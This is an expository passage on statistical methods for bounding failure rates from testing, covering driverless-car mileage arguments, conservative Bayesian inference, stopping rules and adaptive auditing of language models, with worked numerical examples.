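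One of these examples also shows that a hierarchical model can change the quantity being estimated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly and 47% of 1,257 coding questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, which the authors consider an overestimate because reasoning questions dominate. Their model's estimate of overall performance is about 66%, midway between the two areas, mostly because they chose to give the areas equal weight. If 80% of users' tasks were reasoning tasks, 78% would be much closer to the accuracy they experienced. A company that wants the failure rate in use has to take the weights from the operational profile, whichever statistical method it uses.

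Their rule for deciding that two models perform equally well is also risky in small tests. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. With a uniform prior, a model with one failure in 20 tasks has an interval from 1.2% to 23.8%. This contains the interval for a model with 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, which is roughly 8% to 12%. The first interval contains the second only because 20 tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the first model could still have a failure rate of 2%.

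For the 50 prompts with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate depends heavily on the assumed value of d. The bound is 0.53% if d is exactly 10 and 1.7% if d is exactly 1. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for d has a mean of 1. Luettgau and colleagues' prior for the corresponding quantity in their GAIA model has a mean of 10, though that model also includes a separate effect for each task. The runs with no failures don't show which value is right, because they could come from a model with a very low failure rate or from one that always fails on a few kinds of prompt that the 50 happened not to include. Past tests of similar models that include some failures would be better evidence about d.

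Testers without such evidence can still calculate a bound by counting a prompt as failed if any of its 20 runs fails, then applying the Clopper-Pearson method to the 50 prompts. A random prompt is at least as likely to fail at least once in 20 runs as it is to fail in a single run, so an upper bound on the 20-run probability is also an upper bound on the single-run failure rate. This gives 5.8% again, now as a valid confidence bound however strongly the runs of one prompt depend on each other. If the testers can still change the design, running 1,000 independently chosen prompts once each would take the same number of runs and, with no failures, give a bound of 0.30%.

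## Driverless cars: what can be claimed when only part of the prior is known

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless car as safe as human drivers would have a failure rate of about one death in 92 million miles, far lower than any rate a language-model test could measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least this safe.

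### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial and use the same calculation as for red-team prompts with no harmful output. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone.

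In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "silly" because the calculation assumes only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair for cars already on sale, but RAND was asking about evidence before release.

The mileage has turned out to be feasible. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove 50 million of those miles in the last three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Had nobody died, the 95% upper confidence bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate.

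But there has been at least one death. An Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car. With one death, the upper confidence bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, and lowering it to the human rate would take 435 million miles. Any other deaths would raise both figures.

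The national death rate counts deaths whoever was at fault, so leaving this crash out would favour the company, even though many people would not call it a failure by the Waymo. The comparison is also biased against the company, because a fatal collision between two cars adds one death to the national total but would appear in the records of both cars' operators. The national rate also covers every kind of road, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.

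Less severe crashes are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo itself reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark in five metropolitan areas. Clubic gives the difference as 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Clubic also says Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

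### The least favourable prior

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven. In the message that Jones was answering, Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, calls this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that gave some confidence in its safety beforehand. A Bayesian assessor can account for such precautions in the prior, but has to specify much more than they know to give a full prior. For example, the informative Beta prior for the contrast agent had a median risk of one in 700 million, a figure that no one had judged to be right.

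Strigini and his colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. They use it in Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, and in a longer paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate p is at or below some low value ε, the developers' engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that p meets a less demanding target, t.

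After n trials without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each possible rate by (1 − p)^n. Let A be the total weight of the rates at or below t, and B the total weight of those above it. The posterior probability that the model meets the target is A/(A + B), so the least favourable prior has the smallest A and the largest B. Since (1 − p)^n falls as p rises, the share θ adds least to A if all of it sits at ε. The other 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any of it between ε and t would add to A, so the least favourable prior puts it above t, and as close to t as possible, where it adds most to B. The posterior probability is then at least

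θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n].

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers trials with failures, and this formula is its zero-failure case.

Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that a language model fails on at most 1% of tasks. Before testing, its assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of 0.1% or less. The formula reaches 95% after 83 trials without a failure. If the assessor's probability is only 50%, it reaches 95% after 326 such trials. The 95% upper confidence bound, which doesn't use a prior, falls to 1% after 299 such trials. The table gives the number of trials for other statements about the prior.

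| Engineering goal ε | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 293 | 512 |
| 0.1% | 83 | 326 | 569 |
| 0.5% | 149 | 585 | 1,021 |
| 0.9% | 741 | 2,917 | 5,093 |

With a goal of 0.1%, the two methods need the same number of trials when θ is about 56%. The number of trials rises steeply as ε approaches the target, because the least favourable prior then consists of two nearly equal rates, one acceptable and one not, and telling them apart takes many trials.

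For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at the human death rate and the engineering goal at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. After 275 million such miles, the second assessor could be only 68% sure that the car was as safe as a human driver, although the confidence bound would already have reached the target.

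The assessor can never use the method to claim a rate below ε, however long the test. The statement about θ allows a prior that gives zero probability to every rate below ε, and no number of trials can raise a probability that starts at zero. To support a stronger claim, the assessor would need a further statement about lower rates.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. The prior above gives the lowest probability of meeting the target, but an assessor might instead want the highest probability that the next trial fails. Suppose θ is 0.9, ε is 0.1% and the model has had no failures in 20 trials. If the assessor reuses the prior that puts the remaining 10% of the probability just above the target of 1%, the probability that the next trial fails is 0.18%. The least favourable prior for this question puts that 10% near a failure rate of 5% and gives 0.29%. Zhao and colleagues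 warn that using the least favourable prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism.

### After a death

A single failure can make the conservative answer far worse. The probability that a particular one of n trials fails and the rest succeed is p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which approaches zero as p does. The least favourable prior now puts the share θ at the lowest possible rate instead of at ε, because an almost perfect car would almost never have had the accident. If a rate of zero were possible, the guaranteed posterior probability would be zero after any number of miles. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, reasoning that a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

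With this limit and θ at 0.9, the same method would require about 1.56 billion miles to show that a car is as safe as human drivers if there were one death, compared with 69 million if there were none. The confidence bound would require 435 million miles with one death. Raising the lower limit to 10⁻¹² would reduce the method's requirement with one death to about 920 million miles. That requirement therefore depends on a limit that hardly anyone could check, and that has almost no effect when there are no deaths.

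The paper's examples use stricter targets. With a target of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles and one observed death, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Zhao and colleagues defend the higher figure as in the interest of public safety. It protects against priors that are optimistic for no good reason, but it also allows for a strange prior in which a car that meets its goal of about one death in 9 billion miles must be about 100,000 times safer still. An assessor who finds this implausible can add a constraint to exclude it and get a less pessimistic answer.

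### A failure rate of exactly zero

Some assessors think a system may have no faults, which a prior can represent by giving some probability, P₀, to a failure rate of exactly zero. This can make sense for a simple safety device. It is more plausible for a short program with a mathematical proof of correctness than for a car, whose tyres can burst. It is also hard to defend for a language model that samples its outputs, since almost any text has some probability of appearing.

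A system with a zero rate always passes, so failure-free trials raise this probability to

P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)m],

where m is the chance of n trials without a failure, averaged over the rest of the prior. If that rest is uniform, m is 1/(n + 1). Starting from an even chance of perfection, 100 trials without a failure raise it to 99.0%. With a Jeffreys prior for the rest, they raise it to 94.7%. If the only alternative to zero is a rate of 0.1%, they raise it only to 52.5%, because most systems with that rate would also pass.

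A conservative assessor therefore can't become much surer of perfection by testing. The rest of the prior could lie just above zero, where no realistic test would detect the difference, and the probability of perfection would stay at 50%. If the assessor is also 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the guaranteed probability can rise to at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

Giving some prior probability to a failure rate of zero is more useful for predicting how long a system will run without failing. Suppose a system had an even chance of a zero failure rate before testing, and it has just completed n trials without a failure. The least favourable prior puts the other half of the probability on a single nonzero rate. If y is the chance that a system with this rate passes n trials, the probability of n further successes is (1 + y²)/(1 + y), which has a minimum of 83% when y is about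 0.41. A uniform prior, with no special weight on zero, would give only about 50%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces minimum probabilities of this kind to a 2013 paper by Strigini and Povyakalo.

### Where θ comes from

One objection is that the method only moves the difficulty from choosing a prior to choosing θ. The car needs 144 million miles if θ is 0.8 and 69 million if θ is 0.9. At 0.95 it needs no trials, because the assessor is already 95% sure that it meets the target. A company that wants to release its car therefore has an incentive to choose a higher θ, and a record without deaths cannot show whether that choice was right.

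Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that, having passed the same checks, later proved safe. The assessor should then lower this fraction to allow for doubts about the data, and may raise it after simulated driving without failures. Strong evidence of this kind would be hard to find for whole cars. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of comparable cars meet the goal, an assessor would need 29 earlier designs that had all met it. Showing from driving alone that any one of them had met the goal would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

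According to the paper, most of the support for θ will therefore probably come from a separate safety system that does not rely on machine learning. Such a system might do no more than stop the car safely, and engineers can test and verify it by conventional methods. If it works, the car can avoid accidents even when the main software makes mistakes. Its record in other vehicles, or a proof that its program matches the specification, could justify a high θ without billions of miles of test driving. A language model has no built-in equivalent, although a simple program that checks its actions could play this role for some kinds of failure.

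This is a reasonable answer in principle, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding support for beliefs as strong as these examples need still requires research. They also argue that a full prior needs the same evidence and makes it harder to notice when that evidence is missing. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in 1993. Airliners need an accident probability of around one in a billion per hour, and the flying they do before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence people already had in them. In his message about the RAND study, Strigini says that confidence after safe operation still "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

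### Evidence from an earlier version

Companies update driverless cars during testing, so much of the mileage comes from software no longer in use. As with the retrained language model, an assessor has to decide how much weight to give the old trials. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor for the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is easier to state than a weight.

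Here, the assessor has a probability θ that the old version meets its goal, and φ for the comparison, but no separate probability for the new version. If θ + φ is more than 1, the least favourable prior has three parts:

- With probability θ + φ − 1, both versions have a rate of ε.
- With probability 1 − θ, both have a rate just above the target.
- With probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the target.

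If θ + φ is 1 or less, the guaranteed probability is zero. Trials of the old version can provide evidence against the second possibility but not the third, so only trials of the new version can rule out the third.

Suppose the old version of the language model, with its 1% target, has passed its 83 trials and θ is 0.9. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse (φ = 1), the new version needs no trials. It needs 24 if φ is 0.99 and 218 if φ is 0.8. For cars, after 69 million miles with the old version, Zhao and colleagues report that the new version needs about 19 million more miles if φ is 0.99, which is over a quarter of the original mileage, and about 170 million if φ is 0.8.

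Surprisingly, the last figure exceeds the 69 million miles needed to assess the new car from scratch with θ = 0.9. According to the paper, starting from scratch would require direct grounds for 90% confidence in the new version, and the assessor has only a comparison with the old one. If the safety system that justified θ is unchanged and still suits the new software, the assessor may have those grounds and can start again. Otherwise, the higher figure applies.

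More passed trials for the old version can make the claim about the new one harder to support. If the old language model passes 10,000 trials instead of 83, the new version needs 1,293 trials when φ is 0.8. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would almost never pass 10,000 trials, so the run strongly favours the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is bad. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. Yet such a run gives an assessor little reason to become less confident in the new model. Two probabilities alone can guarantee little, so it would help to add a judgement about how much an update is likely to change the failure rate.

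Salako and Zhao find a similar reversal when the assessor doubts that trials are independent. They let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous trial failed. Unless the assessor is confident enough beforehand, a long run of successes eventually lowers the guaranteed confidence, and in some cases a test with a few failures gives more confidence than a test with none. This is probably because an unreliable system whose failures come in clusters can also have long runs of successes, and a few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering.

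Developers could try to avoid these problems by extrapolating a downward trend in disengagements across versions, but Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests and unsafe as evidence for release. A disengagement is when a human driver takes over from the software. Driverless-car companies in California have to report disengagements, which are much more common than serious crashes. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and react less quickly, so fewer disengagements can partly reflect worse supervision. Even if the software has improved on average, the latest update could have made the car much worse, and the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

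### Sets of Beta priors for language models

HIP-LLM, a framework for language models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, lets an assessor be vague about the prior in a different way. The assessor gives ranges for the prior's parameters instead of a probability θ, and the framework calculates the posterior for every prior in the resulting set. This approach is called imprecise probability. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, and the priors are all the Beta(a, b) distributions with a and b each between 1 and 3. The posterior mean for heads, (3 + a)/(10 + a + b), then ranges from 29% to 43%. The paper gives a range of 31% to 38%, which is too narrow to cover all of these priors.

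For a language model with no failures in 20 tasks, the same set of Beta priors gives 95% upper credible bounds from 12.2% to 24.9%, so the choice of prior could double the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference would give only the least favourable bound, but it would allow priors of any shape. Beta priors are all smooth curves, so none of them divides its probability between two separate rates as the least favourable prior does. The 24.9% bound is therefore the worst case only for an assessor who has reason to believe that the prior has a Beta shape.

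HIP-LLM applies the idea at several levels. It divides a model's tasks into domains such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains such as Python and C++. Within a domain it uses partial pooling, as in the hierarchical models for grouped test questions, so the results for Python also inform the estimate for C++. The assessor gives ranges for four numbers that control the average success rate in a domain and how similar its subdomains are. The method then combines the results using weights from the operational profile, and these weights can also be uncertain. It produces a range of posteriors for the failure rate, and another for the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure.

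These ranges don't cover every doubt about the prior. HIP-LLM assumes that failure rates in different domains are independent, because coding and law, for example, call for different skills. If the assessor's uncertainty about the failure rate in each of two equally weighted domains has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independence implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points for their average. It would be 2 points if the two rates rose and fell together, as they might if a retrained model had become worse at following instructions of every kind. Widening the range for any of the four numbers would not correct this, because every prior in the set treats the domains as independent.

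## One failure at the sixtieth trial: how the stopping rule matters

A model passes 59 trials, fails on the 60th, and testing ends there. To calculate a confidence bound, we also need to know why the testers stopped. They may have planned to run 60 trials or to stop at the first failure.

### Three bounds from one record

If the testers planned 60 trials, the number of failures could have been anything from 0 to 60. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound U is the rate at which one failure or none has a probability of exactly 5%:

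(1 − U)^60 + 60U(1 − U)^59 = 0.05.

The solution is 7.7%.

If they planned to stop at the first failure, the number of failures was always going to be one, and the number of trials was random. The lower the failure rate, the longer the run tends to be, so the bound is now the rate at which a first failure on trial 60 or later has a probability of 5%. This happens exactly when the first 59 trials succeed:

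(1 − U)^59 = 0.05

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/59).

This gives 5.0%, the same confidence bound as for a planned test of 59 trials with no failures. The two plans therefore lead to different conclusions about a failure rate of 6%, for example. At that rate, 60 planned trials would produce at most one failure 11.8% of the time, so the test with a fixed number of trials does not reject 6%. The first 59 trials would all succeed only 2.6% of the time, so the test that stops at the first failure does reject it.

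The Bayesian calculation uses only the probability of the actual record at each failure rate p. That probability is 60p(1 − p)^59 under the first plan and p(1 − p)^59 under the second. The first has a factor of 60 because the single failure could have come at any of the 60 trials. This factor is the same for every p, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized, and a uniform prior becomes Beta(2, 60) under both plans. The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds U is (1 − U)^60 (1 + 60U). This equals 5% at U = 7.5%, which is the credible bound.

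If the prior depends on the plan, the two plans again give different credible bounds. Jeffreys's rule gives a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior when the number of trials is fixed in advance, but a prior density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)) when testing stops at the first failure. The credible bound is 6.3% under the first plan and 4.9% under the second.

### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence that the data provide about p. Two results whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor should therefore lead to the same conclusion, so the testers' plan should make no difference here. The principle has some intuitive appeal. If two testers watch the same 60 trials, one intending to stop at 60 and the other at the first failure, it seems odd that they should report different bounds for the same model because they would have stopped at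 different points had the first failure come at another trial.

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others that seemed easier to accept. One is that results with the same value of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information about p, are equivalent evidence. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one actually run matters. Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it conflicted with controlling how often people draw wrong conclusions from data. Mayo and others dispute his proof, while some statisticians defend it or have offered new proofs.

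Frequentists reply that the stopping rule determines which other results were possible, and so how often a method goes wrong. Stopping at the first failure means stopping at a moment that makes the model look bad. If testers always did this but used the formula for a planned number of trials, the upper bound would be above the true failure rate more often than necessary. For a model with a failure rate of 5%, its coverage would be about 99%. Stopping at a moment that makes the model look good lowers the coverage instead.

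### Adding trials until the bound looks acceptable

Suppose a tester wants to report a 95% upper confidence bound below 5%. This takes 59 trials if the model never fails. If it fails once, the tester continues to 93 trials in total, or to 124 if it fails twice, and so on, each time calculating the bound as if that number of trials had been planned from the start. The table shows how often this procedure gives a bound below 5%, and therefore a wrong one, for a model whose true failure rate is exactly 5%.

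| Tester is willing to go up to | Failures allowed by then | Chance of a bound below the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 trials | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 trials | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 trials | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 trials | 3 | 10.6% |
| 208 trials | 5 | 12.6% |
| 311 trials | 9 | 15.4% |

By 311 trials, coverage has fallen from 95.2% to 84.6%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary test continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. This applies to a model whose failure rate is exactly at the target, and the rejection could take an enormous number of trials. A model that fails on 10% of tasks is unlikely to pass, because its observed failure rate soon settles near 10%. But if the model's failure rate is 6%, its chance of passing nearly doubles, from 2.6% to 5.0%, when the tester is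 willing to go to 153 trials.

### When the posterior stays valid

A Bayesian with a uniform prior could do the same, stopping as soon as the 95% credible bound falls below 5%. This takes 58 trials with no failures, 92 with one, and one fewer than the table lists at every later stage. If the tested models' failure rates follow the uniform prior, 4.8% of the models that pass after 58 trials have a true rate above 5%, as do 5.0% of those that pass after 92. The share is at most 5% in every later group too, so it is at most 5% among all the models that pass, however long the tester continues.

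But for one model with a true rate of 5%, the chances of passing at each stage add up much as in the table, and the credible bound will eventually fall below 5%. The two results are compatible because the first is a share of the models that pass, and the second is the chance that a particular model ever passes.

Psychologists have argued about optional stopping since 2014, when Jeffrey Rouder published simulations to show that it is no problem for Bayesians. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats those simulations. In one, half the datasets came from a distribution with a mean of zero and half from distributions whose means were drawn from the prior. Sampling continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until there were 25 observations. Datasets with posterior odds of 3.5 to 1, for example, had come from the favoured hypothesis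 about 3.5 times as often as from the other. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows mathematically that this agreement does not depend on the stopping rule.

But the simulation draws its true means from the same prior that the analysis uses, as the simulated 20-question tests did with a uniform prior. De Heide and Grünwald show that the agreement can break down when the data come from a fixed value instead. They conclude that people can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their prior represents beliefs they would bet on. Few people would bet on a uniform prior for a failure rate. If every model a company tests has a failure rate just above 5%, every pass is a mistake, and testers willing to run more trials will wrongly pass more models.

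### Bounds for any stopping time

Frequentists can keep their guarantee under free stopping by treating a test as a series of bets. Imagine a tester who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that a model's failure rate is at least 5%. Each success multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. These multipliers compare how probable each result is at a failure rate of 1% and at 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

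0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1,

and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. No stopping rule can then give the tester more than £1 on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20.

The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches £20. Reaching £20 takes 73 successes if there are no failures, compared with 59 in a planned test, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of successes needed. After one failure in 60 trials, the tester has only £2.28.

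To get an upper bound, the tester plays this game against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates against which the money has not reached £20. The bound depends on how the tester bets. If the tester spreads the first pound evenly over all rates lower than the one being tested, one failure in 60 trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10.8%. This is well above the 7.7% for a planned test, but it has at least 95% coverage even if the tester had no plan for when to stop.

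### Audits that look for weak spots

Zhou and colleagues apply this kind of betting to audits in which the auditor also chooses what to test next. An auditor who sees a model struggle with chemistry, for example, will naturally ask more chemistry questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the share of failures in such an audit is weak evidence about the average failure rate, because users don't choose their tasks that way. The auditor instead looks for a "failure mode", a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and has an average score below a threshold.

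It tests two claims, one of which is that the model has no failure mode. Each failure increases the money bet against this claim, and each success reduces it. If the claim is true, the average score is at or above the threshold in every group the auditor is allowed to choose, so the bets cannot be profitable on average, whichever groups the auditor chooses. The auditor can therefore change which groups to test at any time without losing the guarantee.

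The auditor claims that, after a stated number of observations, the search will have settled on groups below the threshold. Rejecting this claim means that the model has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method valid at every stopping time can usefully reject it before that number is reached, because the auditor might still find a failure mode. An early run of successes therefore can't end an audit, although an early failure can.

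A pass shows that the model is free of failure modes only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one whenever one exists. In experiments on science questions, auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed simulated models that had become worse at chemistry. An auditor that retrained a predictor of the model's scores after each answer found the problem much more often. An auditor that already knew where the problem was needed only about 15 to 25 observations.

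The other experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories and usually concluded that the system was not robust. A random sample with the same threshold would have favoured the system, because its overall agreement was above 83%.

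### Choosing the next prompt

Adaptive sampling can also save money on repeated runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026; extended from a 2025 workshop paper) gives each prompt in a benchmark its own success rate, with a Beta prior updated after every run. It then estimates how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. If g is the posterior probability that a prompt's success rate is above the threshold, that prompt contributes g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. The next run goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce this variance most.

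A prompt that has failed five times in a row almost certainly has a success rate below 90%, so the method runs it few more times. On two benchmarks for AI agents, ALFWorld and GAIA, the method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than cycling through the prompts in order. It needed over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers.

The method saved nothing on JailbreakBench, where success means refusing a harmful request and the threshold was 95%. The model refused nearly every prompt almost every time, so there were few clear failures to skip. With the experiment's Jeffreys prior, it takes 38 refusals in a row to become 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, and nearly every prompt needed that many. At a threshold of 80%, nine refusals are enough. The method could then use its remaining runs on the few doubtful prompts, and at thresholds of 80% or lower it saved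 54–84%. Safety testers usually care about high thresholds, so the lack of savings at 95% may be more relevant to them.

The savings on the agent benchmarks also depend on the reference used to measure error. Kher and colleagues used the posterior computed from every stored run. By that measure, with an average of ten runs per prompt on GAIA, cycling in order had 3.4 times the error of the adaptive method. Measured against a plain count of prompts whose observed success rate was above the threshold, the ratio was only 1.11 on GAIA and 1.02 on ALFWorld. The plain count is itself noisy with 20 runs per prompt, so neither comparison reliably shows how much closer the adaptive method gets to the truth.

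They say the posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next prompt. As above, this is true on average over the prior and if the statistical model is right. In another study, they used language models to grade answers from 1 to 5. One of their statistical models assumed that an answer's grades clustered around a single point, but one grader often split its grades between the two ends of the scale. The 90% credible intervals then contained the true value in only 13–23% of runs. Adaptive sampling made the problem appear sooner because it concentrated on the answers the statistical model described worst.

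The method also treats the benchmark's prompts as fixed, so it doesn't estimate a failure rate over the operational profile.

### Testing, repairing and retesting

After a failure, developers usually try to fix the problem and test again. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) discuss a computer system for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted 99% confidence that it would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,603 demands without a failure. If the system failed during the test, engineers would have to repair the fault, and one proposal was then to repeat the test from the beginning.

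This ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it seems. A developer who can repeat the test indefinitely will eventually pass it, even if the repairs do nothing. Suppose retraining a language model never changes its failure rate of 5%, and each version gets a fresh test of 59 trials. Each version has a 4.8% chance of completing its test with no failures. The chance that at least one version has passed is 39% after ten versions and just over 50% after 14.

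Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that uses a uniform prior and carries the earlier counts forward. If the system fails on demand 1,000, the repaired system must complete 5,635 further demands without failure. If it fails on demand 4,602, the last one required by the Bayesian version of the test, the repaired system must complete only 2,033. They prefer a stricter rule based on the probability of no failures in a stated number of future demands. Under a version of this rule with the same initial test, even a failure on the last demand leads to a second test longer than the first, at 4,627 demands.

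Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This ignores both the benefit of removing a fault and the risk of introducing a worse one, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. A retrained model has its own failure rate, so using the old trials to estimate it requires a judgement about how the versions are related.

The analysis then has to account for selection among versions. A company that may test up to ten versions can divide the 5% risk of error among them. Each version then needs 104 trials without a failure, instead of 59, to support an upper bound of 5% on its failure rate. A Bayesian would use one prior for all the versions, so that nine failed attempts lower expectations for the tenth. A separate uniform prior for each version would ignore this information.

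### Reusing the same test

Even this correction assumes that each version faces new tasks. If developers train a model on the task it failed and then repeat the same 60, a run with no failures may show only that the model has learned that task. The problem can also arise without training on the test tasks, if developers use the test scores to decide what to change.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to an AI agent and keep those that score better on a fixed benchmark. Its method, REUSE, gives the proposing system only the accepted change, if any, and not the scores, so the benchmark can influence later proposals only through the sequence of decisions. REUSE divides a 5% risk of any false improvement among all the sequences that could occur. With eight proposals per round, each proposal in the first round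 gets 0.16%. By the tenth round, if REUSE has accepted two changes, each proposal gets about two in a billion.

In the experiment, a language model had 200 rounds to improve a program that classifies forest cover. With a benchmark of 2,000 examples, accepting the best-scoring proposal led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, about 19% of all accepted proposals. REUSE had none, and its final programs were almost as accurate. A simpler method, which corrects for the number of comparisons but ignores the influence of earlier decisions, also had none, though it made much less progress with the smaller benchmark. The experiment therefore shows the harm from selection and repeated testing more clearly than any extra harm from reuse.

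REUSE is also hard to follow with a language model, because its main assumption no longer holds if anyone reads the failed outputs before the next round of training. Developers can still read them if they keep a separate set of tasks, drawn from the operational profile, for testing the version they intend to release.

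## Release after 1,000 trials without a failure: which interval supports the decision

A company has held back tasks, drawn at random from the operational profile, to test the model version it hopes to release. It decided in advance to run 1,000 of them once each, and the model completed them all without a failure. The first customer plans to use the model 1,000 times. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues complain that Miller's methods and HiBayES estimate only the failure rate, when a more practical measure is the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. An interval for p does not give this probability, and different ways of calculating it from the same 1,000 trials give very different answers.

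### The next 1,000 uses

For a known failure rate p, the chance that m independent uses all succeed is (1 − p)^m. A Bayesian who doesn't know p averages this chance over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive probability. With a uniform prior and n trials without a failure, it is

∫ (1 − p)^m (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Here that is 1,001/2,001, or 50%. The same answer comes from taking the uses one at a time. The first succeeds with probability 1,001/1,002. If it does, the assessor updates the posterior, and the second succeeds with probability 1,002/1,003. Each denominator cancels the next numerator until only 1,001/2,001 is left.

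| Basis for the forecast | Chance that 1,000 uses all succeed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Jeffreys posterior | 71% | 0.5 |
| Uniform posterior | 50% | 1.0 |
| Upper confidence bound, 0.30% | 5% | 3.0 |

The 100% figure for the chance of 1,000 successes assumes that the observed failure rate is the true one, which 1,000 trials can't justify. The 5% figure comes from the upper 95% confidence bound, the failure rate at which 1,000 trials have a 5% chance of producing no failures. The customer's 1,000 uses are a run of the same length, so they have the same 5% chance at that rate. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of 1,000 successes is at least 5%.

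The two Bayesian answers differ because of the prior's first parameter, a. After a long test of n trials without a failure, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a probability of roughly (n/(n + m))^a that the next m trials will also have no failures. When m = n, this is 50% for the uniform prior (a = 1) and about 71% for the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5). The informative prior for the contrast agent (a = 0.042) would give about 97%.

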